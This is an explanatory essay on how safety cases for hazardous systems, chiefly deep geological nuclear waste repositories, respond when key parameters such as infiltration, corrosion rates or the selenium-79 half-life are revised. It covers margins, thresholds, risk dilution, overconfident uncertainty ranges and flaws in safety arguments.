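# How Safety Cases Hold Up When Key Parameters Are Revised: Nuclear Waste, Other Hazardous Industries and Advanced AI

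## What is a safety case, and where do uncertain parameters enter it?

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a hazardous system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways write them, and researchers have recently proposed them for advanced AI. A safety case has to persuade a regulator, so it tends to be long. It nearly always includes a calculation, which nearly always depends on a few parameters whose values nobody knows well.

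Later measurements sometimes change one of those numbers by a factor of three, ten or more. The conclusion may then no longer hold. It may also survive, either for a good reason, such as reserves that the operator had already documented, or for a bad one, such as new arguments that the operator looked for after the old one failed. Radioactive waste repositories, where several countries plan to bury their most dangerous nuclear waste deep underground permanently, are well suited to studying the difference because their safety cases cover hundreds of thousands of years and nobody can test the whole system beforehand.

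### The argument and the calculation inside it

The usual definition comes from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-Closure Safety Case for Geological Repositories* (2004). It defines a safety case as all the measurements, calculations and arguments that an author brings together to support and quantify the claim that people will be safe from the buried waste after the repository is sealed, even when nobody controls the site any more. The agency's replacement text, *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), keeps the core of that definition. Unlike a reactor, which its crew can shut down and repair, a closed repository has to work unattended. The agency also tells authors not to count on archives or warning markers to keep people from digging for more than a few centuries.

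The performance assessment is the part of the safety case made up of linked calculations of how the repository behaves and what radiation dose or release results. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Methods for Safety Assessment of Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* (2012) notes that usage varies from country to country. Many people use "performance assessment" and "safety assessment" interchangeably, while others treat the first as a component of the second. *Generic Post-closure Safety Assessment* (2016), from Radioactive Waste Management, the body then planning Britain's repository, uses "performance assessment" only for the quantitative part. In Britain, the whole argument is called the environmental safety case.

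A safety case also includes other support for the calculation. Natural uranium deposits have stayed in place for very long periods, which suggests that rock can hold such material. Thermodynamics gives reasons to expect copper, used for containers in some designs, to be stable in deep groundwater. The case also contains quality control records, a list of open questions with a plan for each, and a statement of confidence in which the author explains why the project should go ahead. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Experiences in Safety Cases for Geological Repositories (INTESC)* (2009) draws on answers from 19 operators and regulators in 11 countries and reports that waste programmes generally accept this broad view of a safety case.

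Nobody can check a model of the next hundred thousand years against observation, and the Nuclear Energy Agency says this is partly why safety cases emphasize several lines of reasoning. It presents the extra arguments as a way to compensate for weakness in any single one. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard to tell when a safety case has failed, because an author who loses one argument can usually rely on others.

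### From rainfall to dose

The table traces a single radioactive substance from a repository to one person who drinks from a nearby well. The repository is in a dry hill, above the water table, and holds 10,000 containers of waste in tunnels. The figures are invented round numbers and describe no real site. Each row is a sub-model, one component of the overall calculation, with at least one uncertain input. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a millisievert is a unit of radiation dose to the body.

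| Sub-model | Uncertain input | Assumed value | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall and infiltration | Share of the rain that sinks into the rock | 5% of 200 mm a year | 10 mm a year enters the hill |
| Water reaching the waste | Share of that water that drips onto containers instead of flowing round the tunnels | 10%, with 10 square metres of hill above each container | 10 litres a year per container |
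| Container failure | Share of containers that have failed | 1% of 10,000 | 1,000 litres a year touch waste |
| Release | Radioactivity that each litre dissolves | 400,000 becquerels | 400 million becquerels a year leave the tunnels |
| Transport | Share that has not decayed on arrival at the well | 1% | 4 million becquerels a year arrive |
| Dose | Dilution, drinking habits, dose per becquerel | 10,000 cubic metres of well water a year; 750 litres drunk; 0.0001 millisieverts per becquerel | 0.03 millisieverts a year |

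The last step is to compare the calculated result with a limit. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's summary, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that designers keep the yearly dose to the public from the expected course of events below 0.3 millisieverts. The margin is the limit divided by the calculated result, so here it is ten. Some regulators limit risk instead. In Britain, Radioactive Waste Management compares its results with a guidance level of one in a million a year for the person at greatest risk.

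Most of the inputs in the table multiply through to the dose, so three times as much infiltration gives three times the dose. Real calculations are seldom this simple, partly because the inputs in the table depend on other inputs. For example, the 1 per cent in the transport row is the share of the substance that survives the journey. This share equals 2 to the power −T/H, where T is the travel time and H is the half-life of the substance. With a half-life of 20,000 years, a surviving share of 1 per cent implies a travel time of about 133,000 years, which depends on how fast the groundwater moves and how strongly the minerals along the way hold the substance back. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's general description of this arrangement, specialists build detailed models of single processes, and the results become parameters in a simpler model of the whole system. A key parameter, one whose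 value strongly affects the conclusion, may therefore be two or three levels below the number that the regulator sees.

Several rows correspond to barriers, which are natural or engineered components that prevent or delay harm. Radioactive Waste Management lists six kinds for a British repository: the surrounding geology, the solid form of the waste, the container, the material packed around the container, the backfill in the tunnels, and the plugs and seals. Each has several functions; the geology, for example, isolates the waste from people, protects the engineered parts and slows whatever escapes.

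A full assessment repeats the calculation for many radioactive substances and for several scenarios of how the future might go. The French waste agency's 2005 assessment covered a repository that works as designed, one with failed seals, one with containers that leak early, one with a borehole drilled into the waste, and one in which all the main safety functions fail to some extent. Some assessors fix one value for each input, others give each uncertain input a probability distribution and run the calculation many times with randomly drawn values, and many do both. The results of the random runs are only as reliable as the distributions, and in 2012 the Nuclear Energy Agency reported that there was not yet a general international procedure for deriving those distributions.

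The dose row differs from the rest because it depends on an agreement that measurement cannot overturn. Nobody can find out what people will eat and drink in 50,000 years, so regulators and operators agree on a standard person with present-day habits. For the same reason, the Nuclear Energy Agency treats calculated doses in the far future as indicators of how well the repository performs, not as predictions of anyone's health.

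### What kind of uncertainty an input carries

Rain varies from year to year, and more study can describe that variation better but not remove it. The long-run average share of the rain that sinks into the hill, by contrast, has one value under a given climate, and the operator does not know it. The Nuclear Energy Agency calls the first kind of uncertainty irreducible, or aleatory, and the second reducible, or epistemic. It adds that assessors usually do not separate the two, because many uncertainties mix them. The rate at which a barrier degrades, for instance, is a question of knowledge, but a chance event may speed it up. Leaving the two combined makes it harder to tell which ranges later research might revise. A wide range that reflects the weather will probably look much the same in twenty years, but one that reflects ignorance may shrink to a single value as soon as somebody takes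 the right measurement, and that value may lie outside the old range.

The operator also has to choose which value to enter. A best estimate is the value that the evidence makes most likely, while a conservative value is deliberately chosen to overstate the danger. Suppose the best estimate for failed containers in the hill is 1 per cent, as in the table, but the operator enters 10 per cent. The calculated dose rises to 0.3 millisieverts and the margin shrinks to one, so the repository only just passes. Yet if later tests show that 5 per cent of containers fail, the published result still overstates the dose and nobody has to change it. A margin therefore means little unless the reader also knows how cautious the inputs were.

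It can also be hard to tell which parameter values are cautious. Faster groundwater carries radionuclides to the well sooner, which raises the dose, but it may also bring more clean water to dilute them, which lowers it. A high value for groundwater flow can therefore be conservative at one site and optimistic at another. For this reason, the Nuclear Energy Agency wants assessors to judge conservatism by its effect on the safety result rather than assumption by assumption, and notes that this requires a good understanding of the system. An operator without that understanding cannot be sure whether a higher or lower value is safer. The agency added in 2013 that readers may, with some justification, take heavy conservatism as a sign of ignorance.

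New evidence can change a parameter's value or the model itself. Suppose the operator assumes that containers thin evenly at a certain rate. If laboratory tests show faster thinning, the analyst enters the new rate and runs the calculation again. If they show cracking at the welds, the analyst needs a new sub-model, with inputs that nobody has measured yet, because the even-thinning model has no parameter for cracks. The Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes between parameter, model and scenario uncertainty, but warns that the classes overlap and that an assessor can often handle the same uncertainty under more than one of them. An analyst could exploit this overlap by representing cracked welds as a rise in the failed share from 1 to 3 per cent, which would make the revision look small. Whether it is small depends on details the single figure leaves out, such as whether the cracks all open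 in the same century.

### Five replies when a parameter moves

The Nuclear Energy Agency lists five standard ways for operators to handle an uncertain input: show that it does not matter, calculate its effects explicitly, bound it with cautious assumptions, rule the event out as too unlikely or too harmless, or settle it by convention. These strategies deal with a range of possible values. Once a measurement has moved a parameter in the unfavourable direction, the operator has to address the new value, and can do so in five ways.

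1. The margin absorbs the change. If 15 per cent of the rain sinks into the hill instead of 5, the dose triples to 0.09 millisieverts and remains well under the limit.
2. A bounding argument covers it, which means an argument that the system stays safe even at the worst credible value of the parameter. If no credible soil or climate lets more than 40 per cent of the rain sink in, the dose cannot exceed 0.24 millisieverts, whatever the next survey finds.
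3. Another barrier carries the load. If 20 per cent of the containers fail instead of 1, the operator may be able to show that the rock holds the substance back far longer than the earlier calculation had assumed.
4. The design or the permitted use changes. The operator fits covers that deflect the drips, say, or accepts fewer containers.
5. The operator contests the new data. Perhaps the boreholes behind the higher figure all lie in one unusually wet corner of the hill, and the old value stands.

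None of these is improper in itself, but they need different kinds of support. The first needs only a new calculation, provided the rest of the model was sound. The bounding argument depends on who decided that 40 per cent was the most rain that could credibly sink in, and on what evidence. If all the rain sank in, the dose in the example would be 0.6 millisieverts, twice the limit.

Relying on another barrier can be justified, since designers choose several different barriers so that one can make up for another. In the agency's example, slow groundwater and chemical trapping still limit releases if containers fail sooner than expected. But it is fair to ask whether the operator had evidence for the second barrier before needing it, and whether whatever unexpectedly weakened the first barrier also weakens the second. Extra water, for example, may both corrode the containers and carry released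 material to the well faster. An operator who changes the design concedes that the safety case for the old design no longer holds, and the new parts bring uncertain parameters of their own. Operators who contest the data are sometimes right that the new measurement is wrong, but they also have an obvious interest in thinking so.

### Who writes, reviews and decides

The operator writes the safety case, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. In the waste field, the operator is the organisation that will build and run the repository, which Nuclear Energy Agency texts call the developer, implementer or proponent. According to the agency, a regulator will license a repository to operate or close, and in most cases to begin construction, only after accepting a safety case as proof that the project meets the applicable standards. Independent reviewers, often an international panel, examine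 the science but can only advise.

This arrangement makes the operator the first to assess any revised parameter, even though it has the most to lose from the revision. As partial protection, the agency's texts ask operators to make every key assumption traceable to its source, so that an outsider can find which results used the old number. Where experts disagree, the Nuclear Energy Agency expects the safety case to explain the disagreement and deal with the resulting uncertainty. Regulators may also run the calculation with their own models. This is probably the strongest check because it does not depend on the operator's choice of what to vary, but not every regulator has the staff and money to do it.

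A regulator who remains unconvinced can wait for further studies or ask for changes. The Nuclear Energy Agency also lists going back to choose a new design or a different site, or retrieving the waste if it is already underground and the safety case turns out to have missed something important.

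## When does a change in one parameter overturn the conclusion?

Whether a revised parameter overturns a safety case depends on the margin and on how sensitive the calculated dose is to that parameter. Often the dose is roughly proportional to the parameter raised to a power *a*, which measures the sensitivity, so doubling the parameter multiplies the dose by 2 to the power *a*. If the calculated dose was originally below the limit by a factor of *M*, the case fails once the parameter rises by more than a factor of *M* to the power 1/*a*.

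With an illustrative limit of 0.15 millisieverts a year and a calculated dose of 0.015, the margin *M* is ten. If the dose is proportional to the parameter (*a* = 1), the parameter can rise tenfold before the safety case fails. If the dose is proportional to the parameter's square (*a* = 2), the parameter can rise only by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. A new measurement that raises the parameter sixfold would increase the dose to 0.09 millisieverts a year if *a* is 1, which is within the limit, but to 0.54 if *a* is 2, which is more than three times the limit. Readers therefore need to know both *M* and *a* to judge whether a sixfold change overturns the conclusion.

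### A margin from a real application

Sweden plans to bury its spent fuel at Forsmark in copper canisters, packed in clay about 500 metres down in granite. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) requires that the yearly risk of cancer or hereditary harm to a representative person in the most exposed group stay below one in a million. At the prescribed 7.3 per cent risk per sievert, this corresponds to about 14 microsieverts a year (a microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert). *License Application for a Spent Nuclear Fuel Repository in Sweden* (Hedin, 2014) reports what the applicant, the waste company SKB, calculated for canister corrosion, the scenario that contributes most to the risk. The mean dose peaks at 0.15 microsieverts a year in the central case and 1.0 in the least favourable variant, so the limit is about 90 times the peak dose in the first case and 14 times in the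 second.

These peaks all come at the end of the million-year assessment period, and under the Authority's guidance, a strict comparison with the limit is not meaningful beyond 100,000 years.

Hedin also fits a simple formula to the dose from radium-226, which dominates most of the runs. The dose is proportional to the rate at which the fuel dissolves, so *a* is 1 and the whole range of dissolution rates could shift upwards about fourteenfold before even the least favourable variant reached the limit. No single exponent describes the effect of the flow resistance, a measure of how strongly the path through the rock holds back what escapes, because the dose falls exponentially with the square root of the resistance. An error in the resistance therefore changes the dose more when the safety case relies more on the rock. Halving the resistance raises the dose nearly fourfold where the rock cuts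 the dose a hundredfold, but does not quite double it where the rock cuts it only eightfold.

However, losing the rock's delaying effect alone can raise the dose only so far, because at worst the rock holds back nothing. Hedin calculates that the dose would then be about eight times what it is after releases from the canister and clay have passed through the rock. In the variant he examined most closely, this upper bound is about 8 microsieverts, which is still below 14.

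An operator's sensitivity analysis does not usually show which parameters could overturn the conclusion if revised, because it ranks them by how much of the variation in the result they explain. That ranking depends on both the sensitivity to each input and the width of the range the analyst entered for it. In Hedin's fit, the dissolution rate and time together explain 13 per cent of the variation in the radium dose. Adding the flow resistance raises this to 84 per cent, and adding two terms for sorption and diffusion raises it to 99. The dissolution rate therefore ranks low, but a tenfold revision of it would still change the dose tenfold. If the inputs are independent and the result is a product of their powers, an input with exponent *a* contributes to the variation in proportion to *a*² times the square of its spread on a logarithmic scale. Analysts often enter too narrow a range, so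 an input can rank low even if revising it would overturn the conclusion.

A repository may still be safe when a calculation puts it over the limit. *European Pilot Study on The Regulatory Review of the Safety Case* (Vigfusson, Maudoux and colleagues, 2007), written by staff of European regulators and their technical advisers, warns that a calculation with conservative inputs can exceed the target and lead to the rejection of a sound design. An operator in that position can give reasons to expect a lower dose. Hedin lists several for Forsmark, including experiments suggesting that the fuel would hardly dissolve at all by the time the first canisters fail, and estimates that each would lower the dose at least tenfold. He works for the applicant and his estimates are rough, but he published them while the regulator was still reviewing the application.

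### Thresholds

Some barriers work fully until an input passes a critical value. For example, a container wall 50 millimetres thick that corrodes by 10 millimetres every 100,000 years would lose 40 millimetres over an assessment period of 400,000 years, and nothing would escape. If the corrosion rate were 20 per cent higher, the wall would lose 48 millimetres and still nothing would escape. If the rate were 30 per cent higher, the container would open before the period ended.

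The safety case holds only if the corrosion rate is no more than 25 per cent above the assumed value. The formula above gives no such bound, because around the assumed rate the calculated sensitivity is zero and the ratio of limit to dose is infinite. For a threshold, the relevant margin is the critical value of the input divided by its assumed value, which here is 1.25. If all the containers have the same wall thickness and corrode at the same rate, they all open at about the same time.

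In practice, conditions differ from one canister to the next, so the dose changes steeply rather than all at once. In the Swedish calculation, canisters fail only where the highest concentrations of sulphide, which corrodes copper, coincide with the fastest groundwater. In the central case, an average of 0.12 of the 6,000 canisters fail in a million years, and none fail if the clay stays intact. Hedin adds that no canister would fail, even in the position with the fastest flow, if each one met the average sulphide concentration throughout. He offers this as evidence that the assessment is pessimistic, since concentrations at any one spot will vary over time. He may well be right, but it also means that the dose depends on the highest sulphide concentrations and the fastest flows. A few very high sulphide values in new samples could raise the calculated dose several-fold, even if the average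 stayed the same.

The clay, which swells when wet and presses against the canister, also has a threshold, which SKB (2011) sets at a swelling pressure of 1 megapascal. Below that pressure, the assessment has to consider water flowing through the clay, and bacteria that turn sulphate into sulphide could survive there. SKB considers this most unlikely, because a major part of the clay would first have to change into another material. If it did happen, a change in one parameter would weaken two protections, because water would reach the copper more easily and would probably carry more sulphide, which corrodes it.

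### Inputs that move together

In the earlier example of the dry hill, the safety case still held when the share of rain sinking into the rock tripled, but only because the groundwater's travel time stayed at 133,000 years. More water may also make the groundwater move faster. If the travel time falls to a third, the share of the substance left at the end of the journey rises from 1 per cent to about 22 per cent, and the dose comes to 1.9 millisieverts, more than six times the limit. With the two inputs linked in this way, the case fails once the share of rain sinking in rises from 5 per cent to a little over 8 per cent. Infiltration is also the input that rose at Yucca Mountain, the planned American repository in Nevada.

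The same problem applies to the upper limit on how much difference an error about the Swedish rock could make. In SKB's model, groundwater flow also affects which canisters fail. If a survey found faster flow, the rock would be a weaker barrier and more canisters might fail. The factor of eight covers only the first of these effects.

Correlations between inputs matter in probabilistic calculations too, even when each input's distribution is right. Suppose the dose is the product of two inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or 10. The mean dose is about 30 if the inputs are independent, about 50 if they are always equal, and 10 if one is always high when the other is low. With the same treatment of the clay, Hedin reports doses of 0.48, 0.15 and 0.65 microsieverts for three statistical models of the fractures in the Forsmark rock, which SKB calls uncorrelated, semi-correlated and correlated.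 The semi-correlated model gives the lowest dose, so interpolating between the other two would have given the wrong result.

Analysts sometimes ignore correlations when they draw random parameter values and discard impossible combinations afterwards. Wilmot and Robinson, two British consultants writing in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Management of Uncertainty in Safety Cases and the Role of Risk* (2004), warn that people look hardest at the runs with high doses. They therefore remove unrealistic high-dose runs but leave in equally unrealistic low-dose ones, which lowers the mean dose.

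### How greater ignorance can lower the calculated risk

Admitting more uncertainty usually raises a mean dose. If an analyst is 95 per cent sure that the dose lies within a factor of 7 of 1 unit, and the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1.6 units. If the analyst widens that range to a factor of 50, the mean rises to about 7.3 units, because the very high values raise it much more than the very low ones lower it.

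Greater uncertainty about when a release will start can lower the calculated mean dose. Suppose a release is certain to happen once and gives a dose of 1 unit a year for 1,000 years. If it is equally likely to start at any time within 10,000 years, a given year has about a one in ten chance of falling within the release, so the mean dose in that year is about 0.1 units. If the analyst knows less and spreads the start over 100,000 years, the mean dose falls to about 0.01 units. With a limit of 0.05 units, the safety case would then pass only because the analyst knew less about the timing.

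Specialists call this risk dilution. According to Wilmot and Robinson, it first drew attention more than twenty years before they wrote, at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where the proponent had apparently lowered its risk estimates by allowing for more uncertainty about when certain events would happen. It matters for repositories because their risk is most often measured by the peak of the mean dose over time, as Bolado Lavin (2006) notes in *Risk Dilution in a HLW Repository Risk Assessment*. The analyst averages the dose across all runs for each year, then takes the highest average. Short releases that fall in different years in different runs largely disappear in the averaging.

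The lower figure is not obviously wrong. Somebody living in a randomly chosen year of the 100,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of exposure, and the expected total over the whole window is the same in both versions. But the people alive during the release receive the full 1 unit however wide the window is. If the limit is meant to protect the most exposed people, whenever they live, the mean in a given year is the wrong quantity to compare with it.

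Conversely, if geologists narrow the window from 100,000 years to 10,000, the calculated risk rises tenfold even though the repository is no less safe. An operator whose safety case passes only with the wide window has a reason not to commission a study that could narrow it.

How much this matters in a realistic system is less clear. Wilmot and Robinson took an existing model of a Swedish canister with a pinhole that suddenly widens, and ran it 100 times with the widening at a random time between 1,000 and 100,000 years. They divided the average of the runs' peak doses by the peak of the average dose across runs. In the invented example above, this ratio would be 10 for the narrow window and 100 for the wide one, but in their model it was only 1.55, because the clay and rock spread each release over such a long time that releases in different runs overlapped. When they removed much of this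 spreading, the ratio rose to 3.47. They concluded that serious dilution is unlikely in this type of system, although they used only one model and an invented distribution of times. Events with lasting effects, such as a new fault that opens a permanent path, cause much less dilution because after a while most runs include them.

Uncertainty about where wells will be drilled can have the same effect. At SFR, a Swedish repository for operational waste from nuclear plants, drilling rates imply an average of 0.1 wells in the contaminated groundwater, so SKB multiplied the dose from a well by 0.1. But because wells come and go, an average of 0.1 means that a well is there about a tenth of the time, and over a long enough period somebody will probably drink water close to the peak concentration. Wilmot and Robinson regard SKB's multiplication as an apparent case of risk dilution.

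They suggest that regulators routinely ask for the ratio and require operators to justify their approach if it exceeds about 10. Regulators can also ask for the full set of runs and for extra calculations with the event at fixed times. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's guidance includes a similar approach for short-lived events that would push people over the risk limit if they happened. The operator should also calculate the risk to the people who live just after the event and suffer its worst consequences, for several possible dates, and weight each result by the probability that the event has happened by then. For the invented release with the wide window, this gives 0.1 units for a date 10,000 years ahead and 1 unit for a date at the end of the window, compared with a mean of 0.01. Vigfusson and colleagues note that even specialists find it hard to understand risk dilution clearly,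 and they recommend combining probabilistic calculations with a few fixed scenarios.

### The half-life of selenium-79

Selenium-79 is a long-lived product of nuclear fission. Older data tables gave its half-life as about 65,000 years. In 2010, after a survey had found the earlier literature inconsistent, *Preparation of radiochemically pure 79Se and highly precise determination of its half-life* put it at 327,000 ± 8,000 years. Because selenium-79 decays too slowly for anyone to wait for a noticeable drop, the chemists purified selenium from a solution of reprocessed fuel, measured the amount, and counted the decays. The half-life follows from the number of atoms divided by the number of decays per year. The purification matters because any other radioactive substance left in the sample adds decays and makes the half-life look shorter.

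If a half-life is revised to five times its earlier value, the calculated activity starts lower, because fewer of the same atoms decay each year, but it also falls more slowly, which matters for a repository that relies on decay. If *N* is the number of atoms at the start and λ is the decay constant (0.693 divided by the half-life), the activity after *t* years is *N* λ exp(−λ*t*). The activity calculated with the new half-life is lower than with the old one for about the first 189,000 years and higher after that.

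The result is different if the operator determines the inventory by measuring its radioactivity. The initial activity is then fixed, and the longer half-life means that about five times as many atoms must be present to produce it. The revision therefore raises the activity at every later date.

| Years from the start | New activity divided by old, if the number of atoms is fixed | New activity divided by old, if the measured activity is fixed |
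|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.47 | 2.4 |
| 189,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 500,000 | 14 | 72 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | about 5,100 |

The same correction can strengthen or weaken a safety case, depending on when the selenium reaches people and how the operator compiled the inventory. The correction leaves the number of atoms unchanged if the operator calculated the inventory from reactor physics, but leaves the activity unchanged if the operator relied on a count of decays. An inventory that combines both methods needs a separate correction for each batch.

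Selenium also shows the danger of relying on local sensitivities. With the number of atoms fixed, the exponent *a* of the activity with respect to the half-life is λ*t* − 1. With the old half-life, this is zero at about 94,000 years. An analyst who varied the half-life by a few per cent at that date would find almost no effect and might conclude that the parameter was unimportant, yet the actual revision cuts the activity then by more than half. For a large revision, the only safe course is to rerun the whole model with the new value.

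How much the revision matters to a repository depends on selenium's share of the dose. In Sweden's central case, selenium contributes about 0.010 of the 0.15 microsieverts, with the peak at a million years. If that figure rests on a half-life close to the new one, the old half-life would have given roughly a thousandth of it. Even so, the correction would not have changed the conclusion, because selenium's entire contribution is less than a thousandth of the limit.

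At other sites the share may be larger, and the chemistry may matter more than the half-life. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *The chemical state of 79Se in spent nuclear fuel* (2016) describes selenium-79 as important in repository safety assessments. It explains that oxidised forms of selenium dissolve readily and travel with groundwater, that reduced forms dissolve only slightly, and that selenium's behaviour inside fuel is poorly known. X-ray experiments described in ESRF's *Probing selenium nanowire formation using X-ray absorption spectroscopy* (2023) showed that the corrosion products of steel canisters can convert selenium into an immobile form. If this happens reliably underground, rust would help keep selenium from escaping, and a safety case that relied on it would have a new key parameter.

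## How often do stated uncertainty ranges prove too narrow?

A fivefold correction like that of selenium-79 would matter less if the old value's stated error had been large enough to cover it. Scientists normally report a measurement with a standard deviation, a measure of its likely error. If errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, the true value lies within two standard deviations of the measured one about 95 per cent of the time. An analyst who copies the stated error into a probabilistic safety calculation relies on that 95 per cent figure. Anyone can check it by comparing old measurements with later, much more precise ones.

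### Old measurements against new ones

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined past measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants of physics. They counted how often a new result differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation, which should happen about 2 per cent of the time. The reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. This is partly because repeating an experiment reveals random scatter but not a systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument, which shifts every result the same way. The experimenter has to judge how large such an error might be, and Henrion and Fischhoff compare their findings with the overconfidence psychologists find in human judgement generally. When people were asked for ranges that should contain the truth 98 per cent of the time,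 the truth typically fell outside them in 20 to 45 per cent of cases.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, paired the earliest and latest measurements of 340 quantities: 79 masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 magnetic moments of atomic nuclei and 76 neutron scattering lengths. He kept only pairs in which the new error was at most a quarter of the old one, so that the new value could be treated as the true one, and divided the difference between the two values by the old measurement's standard deviation. The 1961 value for the electron's mass, for example, was off by 3.3 standard deviations. Across the three data sets, 15 to 30 per cent of the differences exceeded two standard deviations, compared with the 5 per cent expected under a normal distribution. About 5 per cent exceeded four standard deviations, some 700 times the expected share.

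These figures leave out the worst cases, because Shlyakhter dropped any gap of ten standard deviations or more as a major mistake. The correction to selenium-79 would have been included only if the old half-life of 65,000 years had a stated error of more than about 26,000 years. However, physicists may prefer to remeasure values they already doubt, which would make the sample look worse than measurements in general. About 200 uranium measurements on soil from around a former uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, partly reduce that concern. Lawyers had them repeated on the same samples to establish their credibility for a court case, and the errors followed much the same pattern as in nuclear physics.

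The ranges given for forecasts were even less reliable. Shlyakhter checked the United Nations' 1973 projections of what national populations would be in 1985. Treating half the distance between the high and low estimates as one standard deviation, he again found far more large misses than a normal distribution would produce. American energy projections for 1990 showed the same pattern, whether they were made in 1983, 1985 or 1987. The later projections were somewhat more accurate, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the true values fell outside them about as often.

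To correct for this, Shlyakhter assumes that the true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by an unknown factor of at least 1. The amount by which the factor exceeds 1 follows half a bell curve, whose width he calls *u*. If *u* is zero, the stated standard deviation is right and the errors follow a normal curve. Physical measurements fit a *u* of about 1, and the population and energy forecasts fit a *u* of about 3. The table shows the approximate share of true values that his formula places farther than a given distance from the estimate.

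| Distance in stated standard deviations | Normal curve | Corrected, measurements (*u* = 1) | Corrected, forecasts (*u* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 4% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.0000002% | 1% | 11% |

To contain 95 per cent of true values, a range must therefore extend 3.8 stated standard deviations either side of the estimate for measurements and about 8 for forecasts, instead of 1.96. The uncertainty in many safety-case inputs is expressed as a factor, so the correction applies to the logarithm of that factor. If an analyst is 95 per cent sure that an estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, the corrected factor is about 8 if the estimate is as good as a physical measurement and more than 90 if it is only as good as a population forecast. If the dose is proportional to the parameter, a tenfold margin would cover the first but not the second.

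None of these data sets concerns repositories, so it is a matter of judgement which of the two a groundwater flow or a corrosion rate resembles. Shlyakhter admits that past records are only partly relevant to a new problem and that a standard correction ignores the care taken in a particular study. He recommends applying the correction last and showing it openly, so that readers can remove it. Still, the tendency also appears outside physics and in this century. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found them overwhelmingly overconfident.

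### When the argument itself is wrong

Widening the ranges does not help if the model leaves out the process that matters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of harm holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs has two terms:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

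Suppose the probability of harm calculated in a safety case is 1 in a million. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed argument would mean a 1 in 100 chance of harm, the possibility of a flaw adds 10 in a million. The total is then about 11 in a million, and reducing the calculated probability to 1 in a billion would only lower the total to about 10 in a million.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument tends to raise the probability when the calculated figure is extremely low, because almost any alternative is higher. They agree that in general such doubt could just as well lower the probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking at Oxford put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 1 in 10 to the power 40. No human argument is reliable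 enough for that figure to serve as the overall probability.

The formula's weakness is that someone has to estimate the other two numbers. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start from an estimate that between 1 and 10 in 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. They also cite dose errors in 1 to 2 per cent of hospital drug administrations, and suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation. None of these figures comes from safety cases, and they acknowledge that there are no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments. A safety case gets more review than most journal papers, but it also has more steps where it can go wrong. One collider safety analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere.

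The probability of harm given a flaw is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it is for the collider. In the worked example, the flaw term exceeds the calculated risk only if this probability is above 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100,000, allowing for a flaw would raise the total risk by less than 1 per cent.

An omission in a risk estimate can put the true value outside the stated range, but it does not always do so. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument for a particle collider that had already run for five years. The argument relied on the earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence of safety because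 nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected argument put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the original bound of 2 in a billion.

The two numbers also depend on what counts as a flaw. Nearly every long safety case contains mistakes, but most are harmless. Mistakes that invalidate the conclusion are rarer and much more dangerous. Combining the frequency of all mistakes with the harm from those that invalidate the conclusion, as an estimate based on arithmetic slips could easily do, inflates the result.

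Even when the flaw term makes up most of the total risk, the total can still be within the limit. The central Swedish dose of 0.15 microsieverts a year corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 100 million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the total would reach the Swedish limit of one in a million only if the flawed repository gave people about 14 millisieverts a year, a thousand times the dose that corresponds to the limit. An operator can examine whether particular flaws could cause such a dose. For example, calculating the Swedish dose with no delay in the rock replaces a guess about harm with a bound, but only for that failure.

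Ord and colleagues mainly recommend adding independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million if their flaws are unrelated, but nearly 1 in 1,000 if the flaws would usually come from the same borehole data. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider made three arguments, each assuming that the previous one had failed. The first was that any such black holes would decay. The second was that stable ones would keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. The third was that if stable, neutral ones could destroy the earth quickly, they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

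### A bound that assumes the worst

Engineers met a similar problem with the software in the primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the safety case originally required this system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in that figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported it.

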